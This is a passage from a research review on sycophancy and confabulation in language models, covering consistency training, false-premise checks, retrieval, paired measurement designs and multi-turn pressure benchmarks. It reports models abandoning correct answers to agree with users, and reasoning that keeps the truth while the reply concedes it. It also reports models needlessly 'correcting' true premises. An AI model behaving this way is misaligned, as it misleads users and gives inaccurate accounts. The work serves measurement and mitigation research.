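BCT could make the invented date more persistent. If the model happens to answer "3 July" when it writes its training target, fine-tuning then teaches it to repeat that date. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models can absorb their own false statements during post-training, although they studied reinforcement learning rather than BCT. The outcome would be better if the model had first learned to abstain, because consistency training would then teach it to answer "I don't know" to the loaded question as well. None of the consistency studies described here trained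 a model to abstain before training it for consistency.

Consistency training can also make a model's existing faults worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026) first made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The models went on to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training then raised the rate of wrong confirmations by an average of 18.8 percentage points with ACT and 10.0 with BCT, although the BCT result varied too much between runs to be conclusive.

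Africa and Mani explain that their models' answers were often sycophantic even on neutral prompts, so training copied the sycophancy. The models in the DeepMind study usually gave sound answers to neutral prompts. Earlier post-training also seems to protect against this effect. Across the consistency methods that Africa and Mani compared in Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base models and hardly changed in post-trained ones.

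### Correct suggestions lose influence too

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether a trained model still benefits from a user's correct suggestion in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They applied BCT, ACT and two related methods to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same training questions. They then tested each model on questions it got wrong by itself, adding a suggestion of either the right option or another wrong one.

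Before training, both models followed correct suggestions more than half the time, and did the same with incorrect ones. After training, they followed both far less often. With each of the four methods, the drop for correct suggestions was within seven percentage points of the drop for incorrect ones.

The training data partly explains this. Of the 1,213 suggestions used in training, 239 were right. Gemma's own neutral answer was wrong on 144 of those 239 questions, so BCT trained it to keep a wrong answer when the user suggested the right one. The same was true of 114 questions for Llama. Adjusting the BCT targets for whether the suggestion was right mostly made the training less effective.

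The benefit also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, suggestions always came before the question. When the researchers put them at the end of the prompt instead, ACT removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and BCT made Llama slightly worse than before training. Users push back at the end of a conversation, so a model that has learned to resist beliefs stated at the start may not resist pushback.

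Some apparent resistance came from a bias toward one answer letter rather than from judging the suggestion. After training with one of the methods, Gemma answered D to 54% of plain questions. A model biased toward D will appear to resist suggestions of A, B or C. Accuracy on plain questions fell by at most five points in the main test, so a developer who checked only accuracy and responses to wrong suggestions would have missed most of these problems.

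Other remedies for sycophancy have the same side effect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) steered a model's activations away from sycophancy and found that, under a neutral prompt, its rate of agreement with correct statements about matters such as the shape of the Earth fell from 100% to 70%. The drop was much smaller under two other prompts. The measures that Shapira and colleagues tested, which included a prompt telling the model to "treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate", also made models less responsive to credible sources.

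### Training on true and false challenges together

An obvious response is to train on both false user claims and correct evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one, presented either on its own or as something the user thought.

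They trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two replies more likely relative to the worse one. One training set taught the model to keep right answers under pressure, another taught it to correct wrong answers when given evidence, and a third combined the two. The table shows, in percentage points, how Llama 3.1 8B changed on a set of fact-checking questions.

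| Training set | Yields to pressure | Corrects itself after a note | Corrects itself after the user's evidence | Accuracy without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
| Evidence only | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 | 0.0 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 | +2.6 |

Training on the combined set kept most of the resistance and avoided the damage, but it was less reliable elsewhere. Resistance and updating both improved in 9 of the 16 pairings of four models with four question sets. Qwen3 8B rarely gave in to pressure before training, and training on pressure alone made it give in more often on all four question sets.

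This study is also a better test of whether resistance carries over to ordinary questions, because the method doesn't use the model's neutral answers as its standard. Training on pressure alone changed accuracy without feedback by −8.5 to +7.8 points, with an average of −0.2 across the 16 cases. That gives little support to the idea that one tendency causes both failures. However, accuracy doesn't distinguish invented answers from abstentions.

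Because the notes always supported the right answer and the pressure always supported a wrong one, a model could do well by trusting anything labelled as a reference note and resisting anyone who asks whether it is sure. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they left out false and conflicting evidence. A stricter mixture would also include false notes and users who object correctly without giving evidence.

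An objection such as "Are you sure?" can be useful even though it contains no evidence. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the wrong answers that models correct after a challenge and the right answers they abandon. Its results suggest that such an objection can prompt a model to fix its own mistake if the model has room to reason before replying. *PARROT* (2025), in its review of earlier benchmarks, describes similar results from SycEval, where rebuttals changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A training rule that penalises every change of answer after "Are you sure?" would discourage these corrections.

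The rewards in such training can also treat the two errors equally. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model judges whether a user's answer to a simple sum is right. If the user is wrong, the model earns 1 for saying so and *s* for endorsing the answer, where *s* is how easily agreement sways the grader. If the user is right, the model earns 1 or *s*, whichever is larger, for endorsing the answer and nothing for rejecting it.

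The truthful reply always earns more when *s* is below 1, but agreeing with the user always earns the most when *s* is above 1. The training varies *s* from 0.5 to 1.5 and labels each prompt with the grader's suggestibility, in the hope that a label of zero at deployment will make the model truthful. At zero, a model loses as much by rejecting a correct user as by endorsing a mistaken one, so it gains nothing by being stubborn.

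### Teaching a model to examine premises

Training on false premises pairs a question such as "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?" with a reply that corrects it, and a sound question with an ordinary answer. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares this kind of fine-tuning with special prompts, switching off the attention heads that Yuan and colleagues had found, and procedures that list a question's premises and check each one. In almost every setting, models that improved on questions with false premises got worse on sound questions, because they also "corrected" true premises.

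How much this matters depends on how often people ask such questions. The researchers found false premises in about 13 of 100 real questions to chatbots, and weighted their scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × (score on false premises) + 0.87 × (score on sound questions).

With these weights, losing one point on sound questions cancels a gain of 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7 points, on false premises. By this measure, simply answering the question did better than any of the remedies. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, though. The formula also counts needless corrections and accepted falsehoods as equally harmful, but in medicine the falsehoods may be much worse. The cautionary prompts that helped in the clinical cases may also worsen answers to sound questions.

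The weak point was the premise check. Without reference text, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false premises from questions about cancer, but also 67% of the true ones. Qwen2.5 7B rejected 96% of the false premises and 84% of the true ones.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found nearly the opposite bias when models were asked directly whether a question was sound. On real questions from Reddit, Qwen2.5 7B gave an average score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to questions with false premises. It therefore called most unsound questions sound, although it had called most true premises false in the other test. The tests covered different subjects, but the form of the request probably mattered too. If a model can only weakly distinguish true premises from false ones, rewarding it for corrections may mainly make it correct people more often.

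Tests of this training should therefore include questions without false premises, as *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) does for models that take images and text. It counts correcting such a question as an error. When a question has a false premise, it gives credit to a reply that uses the right premise without mentioning the wrong one, so it would not detect the silent corrections that Li and colleagues studied.

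### When the user takes the claim back

Even after a user admits a mistake, the model may not give the right answer. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, September 2026) tested seven open models, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 questions each from TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro. In each conversation, the user argued for a wrong option with growing insistence, then the conversation ended with an attempt to undo the effect of those arguments.

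The main measure was how much more probability a model gave the wrong option afterwards than in a fresh conversation. For Mistral 7B on MMLU-Pro, the wrong option's probability was 0.09 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 under pressure, and still 0.75 after the user asked the model to ignore the pressure. Qwen2.5 7B recovered much better on TruthfulQA, where the probability rose from 0.10 to 0.93 and then fell to 0.11.

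The table shows how many of the 14 combinations of model and question set returned to normal.

| Attempt to undo the pressure | Recovered |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier preference | 2 |
| User admits having been wrong | 2 |
| System message warns of the earlier pressure | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A factual restatement of the task replaces it | 12 |
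| The pressure is deleted entirely | 14 |

The strict standard required accuracy to return to within one percentage point of its normal level, so some of the failures were partial recoveries. The result for deletion is also almost guaranteed, because deletion leaves little more than the neutral question. In five of the worst combinations, removing only the two most insistent turns reduced the excess probability from 0.46 to 0.28, and it reached zero only when all the pressure was removed.

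Conversations of similar length without pressure left no such trace, and mentioning the false answer without pressure left a smaller one. The pressured conversations also contained the model's own wrong replies, so part of the effect may come from models sticking to what they have already said. Shnaidman couldn't separate this from the effect of the user's claims. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 3B, which recovered far more often with a neutral history.

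Consistency training might be well suited to claims that the user has withdrawn. A withdrawn claim is no longer evidence, so it is reasonable to train the model to answer as it would in a fresh conversation. But while the user still holds the belief, it may be evidence, and training the model to copy the neutral answer would discard it. The training would need to place withdrawn claims at many points in the conversation, given how much position mattered in Gupta and colleagues' results.

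### Looking the answer up

Retrieval, which adds passages from a search or a document collection to the prompt, could help with both kinds of confabulation. It can supply Kalai's birthday to a model that never learned it, or restate that Canberra is the capital when a model is under pressure to give another answer. Shnaidman kept the full pressured conversation and added a block of trusted evidence. Average accuracy was 92.9% with the evidence, compared with 36.8% after a request to ignore the pressure. The rate at which models gave the user's wrong answer fell from 41.2% to 4.3%.

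That evidence came from the benchmarks' own correct answers, so the result shows what a perfect search could achieve. Real passages helped much less when Wang and colleagues gave them to models that were checking premises. The table shows how often each model accepted true premises on questions built from a public database of facts.

| Model | No passages | Four most relevant | All passages | Web search |
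|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.0% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.7% | 44.3% | 12.7% | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B | 15.0% | 42.3% | 9.7% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.0% | 32.0% | 9.3% | not tested |

A few relevant passages helped the small models, but giving them every available passage made them perform worse than giving them none. Web search raised Gemini's score by only two points here and lowered it by two on the cancer questions. MiniCheck, a separate model built to check claims against documents, accepted only 40% to 46% of the true premises, so using a specialized checker didn't solve the problem either.

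Retrieved text can also introduce new falsehoods. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed wrong answers from a lookup tool especially often, so a false passage may be harder to resist than a mistaken user. A false premise in the question can also affect the search. If the system searches for why Australia chose Sydney as its capital, it may find pages about Sydney's history that never mention Canberra. Retrieval prevents some errors caused by ignorance, but it requires the model to judge sources, and a model that gives in to confident claims from users may not be much better at that.

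Training against sycophancy can in turn weaken retrieval. In the study by Ma and colleagues, training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure made it far less likely to use the reference notes, which are much like retrieved passages, on the fact-checking questions. A developer who combines this training with retrieval should test whether the model still corrects a wrong first answer when a passage shows the error, and whether it keeps a right answer when the passage is false.

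## How to measure the two separately, and whether they have improved together

Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions, each with a wrong answer that the user says they believe, and the model repeats the wrong answer in 320 replies (32%). Those replies include some where the model knew the right answer and abandoned it, some where it never knew the answer, and some where it would have made the same false claim anyway. Abstention training and training to resist users' false beliefs affect different kinds of replies, so the developer has to count each kind separately before choosing between the two.

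### Four versions of every question

A paired test asks about the same fact in four separate conversations:

| Version | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "What is the capital of Australia?" | Whether the model knows the fact, and whether it invents or abstains if it doesn't |
| False premise | "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?" | Whether it corrects a falsehood that the question takes for granted |
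| Wrong belief | "I think it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" | Whether it adopts the user's error |
| Correct belief | "I think it's Canberra. What is the capital of Australia?" | Whether it can still learn from a user who is right |

The false premise and the wrong belief should name the same wrong city, so that any difference in the model's responses comes from the form of the prompt.

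Telling the model a correct belief controls for stubbornness, since a model that ignored every stated belief would score well on a test with only wrong ones. This control is most useful on questions the model can't answer alone, because a model that already knows Australia's capital would say "Canberra" whether or not it was told.

Replies need at least four labels: the right answer, the planted falsehood, another falsehood, and an abstention. The false-premise version needs its own labels because it asks for reasons. A model can correct the premise, accept it, or give reasons for choosing Canberra without mentioning the discrepancy. Corrections and abstentions, which *AbstentionBench* combines, also need separate labels. Asking why Australia chose Canberra can also catch models that "correct" true premises.

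### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer asks a model 1,000 neutral questions. The model gets 700 right and 200 wrong, and declines the other 100. The developer then asks the same questions again, this time presenting a wrong answer to each as the user's belief.

| Reply to the neutral question | Questions | Replies that give the planted answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 120 | 17% |
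| Wrong, and the same as the planted answer | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Wrong in another way, or declined | 240 | 140 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |

The raw rate of 32% obscures a large difference between two groups of questions. The model accepts the planted answer on 17% of the questions it could already answer correctly, and on 58% of those where it would have given neither the correct answer nor the planted one.

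Each group needs a different remedy. In the 120 cases where the model gave up a right answer, it needs training to keep that answer when a user disagrees. In the 140 cases where it had no right answer, the same training could at best restore an earlier wrong guess or an "I don't know", so the model needs training to abstain or a source to consult. In the remaining 60 cases, the user's claim changed nothing, so the developer should check the answer key and then look for a falsehood the model has learned.

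The amount of harm also depends on what the planted answer replaced. Suppose 80 of the 140 replies had previously given another wrong answer and 60 had declined to answer, and that no other reply changes between right, wrong and declined. Wrong replies then rise from 200 to 380. The planted answer appears in 32% of replies, the user's claim made it 26 percentage points more common, and the share of wrong replies rose by 18 points. Only the last figure measures how much more often the user is misinformed.

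Now suppose the user suggests the right answer to each of the 300 questions the model couldn't answer, and the model accepts it 58% of the time. The model would then be accepting true and false suggestions equally often, as expected when it has no stored fact to check them against. If resistance training later lowered both rates to 20%, the model would accept fewer suggestions on these questions but would be no better at telling true ones from false ones.

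### What a flip rate hides

Many tests of pushback report a flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after a user challenges it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, broke this rate into parts using about 760,000 replies from eleven commercial models. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line from the user, and asked the model to answer again. A control run left out only the user's line, so the difference between the two flip rates is the effect of that line.

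The control matters because models change their answers even without pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in as many as 26% of its control runs on long arithmetic problems, and a plain flip rate would have counted those changes as sycophancy.

A model's first answer can also be one it rarely gives. Suppose it calls an action wrong in 80% of its replies and acceptable in 20%. If its first answer is "acceptable", its second will often be "wrong", whatever the user says. Huang and Zhang found large shifts of this kind in nine of the ten models in their main analysis. A paired test has the same problem if it counts a fact as known after one correct reply. The developer should use one set of neutral replies to sort the questions and another to measure the baseline.

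The user's exact words affected which models looked sycophantic. On 240 short moral stories, the researchers compared users who stated the opposite verdict with users who disputed the answer without offering another. The effects were, in percentage points:

| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
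| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the rankings for the two kinds of pressure had an average correlation of −0.01. Rankings within each kind agreed well, at 0.82 and 0.88, so random noise probably doesn't explain the lack of correlation between the two kinds. When the models had to answer yes or no, that correlation rose to 0.65, partly because pressure made them say "no" more often whatever the question was. A developer comparing results from two tests therefore needs to check that both used the same kind of challenge and answer format.

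The stories have no agreed right answer, so they can't show whether a model is abandoning a correct one. To test this, Huang and Zhang had six models work out the result of a simple program with two counters. When the user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its wrong answers far more often than its right ones, with a difference of 51 points when the user stated an opposing opinion. It often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% in the control to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite challenges, and most of those replies ended with the right answer.

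When given the same opinion, Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, and it showed no working for most of its flips. In one conversation it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new wrong value. A flip rate does not distinguish Sonnet's corrections, which a developer would want to encourage, from Haiku's capitulations, which a developer would want to prevent.

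The moral results didn't predict the arithmetic ones either. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash moved a lot on the stories but hardly at all on the arithmetic, so a test of agreement on opinions is a poor substitute for a test of agreement on facts.

Models were easier to move when they were uncertain, as in the work on confidence described earlier. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's own verdicts on a story were divided than when all 21 agreed. But most stories fell into the unanimous group, which supplied about half the total movement in the three models that opinions moved most. Similarly, known facts in the invented example have the lower rate but account for 120 of the 260 newly adopted falsehoods.

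### Twenty-five turns of pressure

Challenging a model only once may underestimate how often it eventually gives in. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a second language model plays a mistaken user who argues with the tested model for up to 25 turns. At each turn, the simulated user reads the tested model's latest reply and chooses from 24 tactics, such as appeals to popular opinion. A judge scores how firmly the tested model holds the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0, called collapse, means the model has asserted the falsehood as a general truth.

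The factual half of the test has 100 questions with false premises. If the first reply doesn't state the correct position, the conversation counts as a collapse at turn one. This rule keeps the questions the same for every model, but it counts both failing to correct a premise and giving way under pressure as collapses. The published figures are enough to separate the two. In the table, "correct start" excludes conversations that failed at the first reply.

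| Model | Failed at first reply | Collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 5, correct start | Collapsed by turn 25 | By turn 25, correct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 23% | 65% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 40% | 74% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 46% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 48% | 97% | 97% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 37% | 57% | 32% | 90% | 84% |

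The small OLMo model looks worst after five turns, but among conversations it began correctly, it collapsed less often than three of the four commercial models. This may be partly because a small model starts correctly mainly on easy questions, where its answers are least likely to change. The 25-turn figures are harder to compare because OLMo could read only the ten most recent turns.

Tang and colleagues call the first-reply failures "ignorance", but the opening question already contains the falsehood. A model may be able to explain how traffic lights detect cars and still fail to correct a question that assumes the lights weigh them. Only a neutral question would test whether it can explain this, so the paired test would classify some of these failures differently.

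DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn five in 20% of conversations when the simulated user followed a fixed script, compared with 50% when the user adapted to the model's replies. The model's firmness dropped after 44.3% of the turns that used emotional appeals, about twice the rate for appeals to logic. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already weakening.

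Four of the tested models also produced visible reasoning text, though Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only on some turns. In 50% to 89% of the collapses with reasoning text, that text still contained the correct position. In one conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning called agreeing about the traffic lights a lie and planned a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. The researchers conclude that the models choose to please the user and that ignorance isn't the cause. The evidence against ignorance is stronger than the evidence that the models choose to please. They had usually stated the correct position earlier in the same conversation, so its reappearance in the reasoning shows that they hadn't lost track of it, but not why they conceded.

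The user in this test is always wrong, so the results can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness. A fairer version would include equally persistent users who are right, and long conversations with no disagreement.

Another test of repeated falsehoods seems to give much lower figures. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports that seven models affirmed the false statement in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. These are shares of replies, whereas *SPINE* counts whole conversations. If a model affirmed a falsehood in 12.3% of its replies, and each reply were independent of the others, the chance of at least one affirmation in 25 turns would be

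1 − (1 − 0.123)²⁵ ≈ 96%.

At 0.08% it would be about 2%. This calculation doesn't reconcile the results, because real replies depend on each other and the two tests used different models and users, but it does show that a low rate per reply is compatible with a very high rate per conversation.

### Whether a test without people can measure sycophancy

Sycophancy ordinarily means flattery to gain favour, and some researchers doubt that automated tests measure it. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the common methods, which include giving the model a description of the user, asking "Are you sure?" and having another model grade the replies. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. One used human raters, but only to assess general performance. They recommend narrower terms, such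 as "agreeableness bias", for tests that don't involve people.

They also point out that a test asking "Are you sure?" is hard to distinguish from an ordinary robustness test. Several of the experiments described earlier suggest that a model might change its answer because it is unsure, not to please the user.

For factual questions, the criticism affects what the result should be called more than its value. Canberra is Australia's capital even if a user is flattered by "Sydney", and the paired test can count wrong answers without human opinion. People's perceptions might even mislead, since a user who doesn't know the capital may think the model is agreeing with a correct answer. Human judgement matters more for praise and advice, where there is no other way to settle whether a reply was too agreeable.

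People must also check automated graders. In *SPINE*, Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, the simulated user and one of the tested models. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 turns. That agreement is reasonable for rates as high as 65% to 97%, but too rough to separate models a few points apart.

### Have both failures faded?

Comparing published rates from different years is a poor way to measure progress, because researchers change the questions, the scoring and the models at once. They also tend to test old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of comparisons used models at least a year old.

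A better method is to rerun old experiments on a common set of models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this for 50 widely cited findings and 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect remained by September 2026. They called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the effect was left. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

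The findings closest to confabulation and sycophancy had mixed results:

| Finding | Kind of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | Spontaneous | Expired |
| False statements about niche subjects | Mostly spontaneous | Weakened |
| Invented software packages | Mostly spontaneous | Weakened |
| Abandoning right answers when challenged | Induced | Expired |
| Praise that follows the user's preference | Sycophancy, but not necessarily a falsehood | Strengthened |

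Queen and Zou repeated a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder in which ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews and 55% of its references were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up references, though some other models still did. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the fabrication rate of current frontier models as at or near zero. The "expired" label alone would be weaker evidence, because a fall from 55% to 11% would also qualify if the measured effect is the share of fake references.

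Neither induced nor spontaneous confabulation has followed a single trend. Among spontaneous errors, fabricated citations have declined more than mistakes about niche subjects. This fits the earlier statistical account, since a better model can learn references that appear in many places but not facts that its training text leaves out. Developers may also have worked harder on citations because that failure was so well known.

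Many people call both deference and praise sycophancy, but the two moved in opposite directions. They also changed differently when Shapira and colleagues removed weights from small models. A single score for sycophancy could therefore stay level while one problem improves and the other gets worse.

The expired finding about challenges seems to conflict with *SPINE*, where every commercial model collapsed in most of the factual conversations. Much of the difference probably comes from how much pressure the tests applied. They may also have used different kinds of challenge, and Sonnet 5's results from Huang and Zhang show how much that can matter. A model may have learned to withstand "Are you sure?" but not a user who names a wrong answer and keeps arguing for it.

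A fitted trend can also hide exceptions. Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. The experiments they reran had been public for some time, so developers could have trained models on similar prompts. A model that does well on the old wording may therefore do less well on new wording.

### A trend that depends on the wording

Parikh's study of everyday decisions shows how easily a trend can come from the wording. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked models to answer yes or no to questions such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. The neutral version was "Is Luna the better choice?" and the leading version was "Luna is the better choice, right?" The effect of the leading version was

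P(yes to "right?") − P(yes to the neutral question).

The study tested both options in all 20 decisions, so a model's own preference for Luna or Willow cancels out.

The first version of the paper, based on 45 models collected in July 2026, found that older models agreed more when the user added "right?" and newer ones agreed less. In the October version, which has 106 models, the effect on agreement with the original wording went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5, which looks like steady progress against sycophancy.

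Parikh then tried two other wordings of the same decisions. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a model's place in its family's release order and the effect of "right?", averaged over six families. A negative value means that "right?" tends to have less effect on newer models.

| Neutral question | Yes when neutral | Yes to "right?" | Yes to "maybe?" | Correlation with release order |
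|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% | −0.50 |
| The same, after naming both Luna and Willow | 31% | 29% | 59% | −0.32 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% | −0.11 |

The trend was clear only with the first wording. The correlation of −0.32 depended largely on the GPT family and on models that almost never said yes, and the correlation of −0.11 was not statistically significant. Changes in the neutral rate explain much of the difference between wordings. When a new wording raised a model's neutral rate by 10 points, its agreement with "right?" rose by only about 6 points, so the measured effect fell by 4 points for the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5's effect was −19 with the first wording, −2 when the question named both options, and −51 with "Should I go with Luna?"

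The resistance that did appear was narrow. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" but 48 points more often when the user said they had settled on a choice. A model that had learned to discount users' preferences should have resisted both phrasings. Nearly all the models also agreed more with the tentative "maybe?" than with "right?"

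Parikh suggests that if developers trained against requests of this form, the problem would look cured on a fixed test even though models still gave way to other wordings. None of the checkpoints from four open training pipelines resisted "right?", which fits that suggestion but doesn't show what the commercial developers did. These decisions have no right answer, so none of the replies is a confabulation. Anyone running the paired test should still change the wording between releases and report the neutral rate beside every effect.

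### Why improving together does not prove a shared cause

Fabricated citations and caving to challenges both became less common. A single tendency to over-comply may have weakened, but greater knowledge could also lower both rates without changing that tendency. Suppose a newer version of the model in the invented example answers 900 of the 1,000 neutral questions correctly. When it doesn't know the answer, it guesses and abstains in the same proportions as before, and it adopts planted answers at the same rates within each group.

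| Measure | Older model | Better-informed model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to neutral questions | 20% | 7% |
| Replies that give the planted answer | 32% | 22% |
| Guesses wrongly when it lacks the right answer | 67% | 67% |
| Gives up a right answer to the user | 17% | 17% |

The upper two rows show both failures improving together. The lower two show that the model is as ready to guess and to defer as it was before. The failures became less common only because its developer taught it more facts, which left fewer questions on which it could make either error.

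Several other changes could produce parallel trends. A search tool can supply both a missing reference and evidence against a user's mistake. A developer could also add examples of abstention and pushback to the training for the same release, so that two separate remedies take effect together. In *SPINE*, Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed in 74% of the conversations about false premises but 21% of those about stereotypes, which makes targeted training a plausible explanation. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to hold to a factual claim against a persistent user.

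Diverging trends also wouldn't show whether one mechanism produces both failures. Even if one did, a developer could train a model to avoid fake references without changing its deference to users. The narrow resistance to "right?" shows how specific such improvements might be.

The lower two rows of the table would be better measures to follow across releases than the upper two. If both fell together in many independent model families, a shared cause would become more likely, though developers may copy each other's training methods. The experiment suggested earlier would give stronger evidence, by testing for deference to users in a model trained only to abstain. The test would include correct user beliefs, to check that the model hasn't just learned to ignore what users say.
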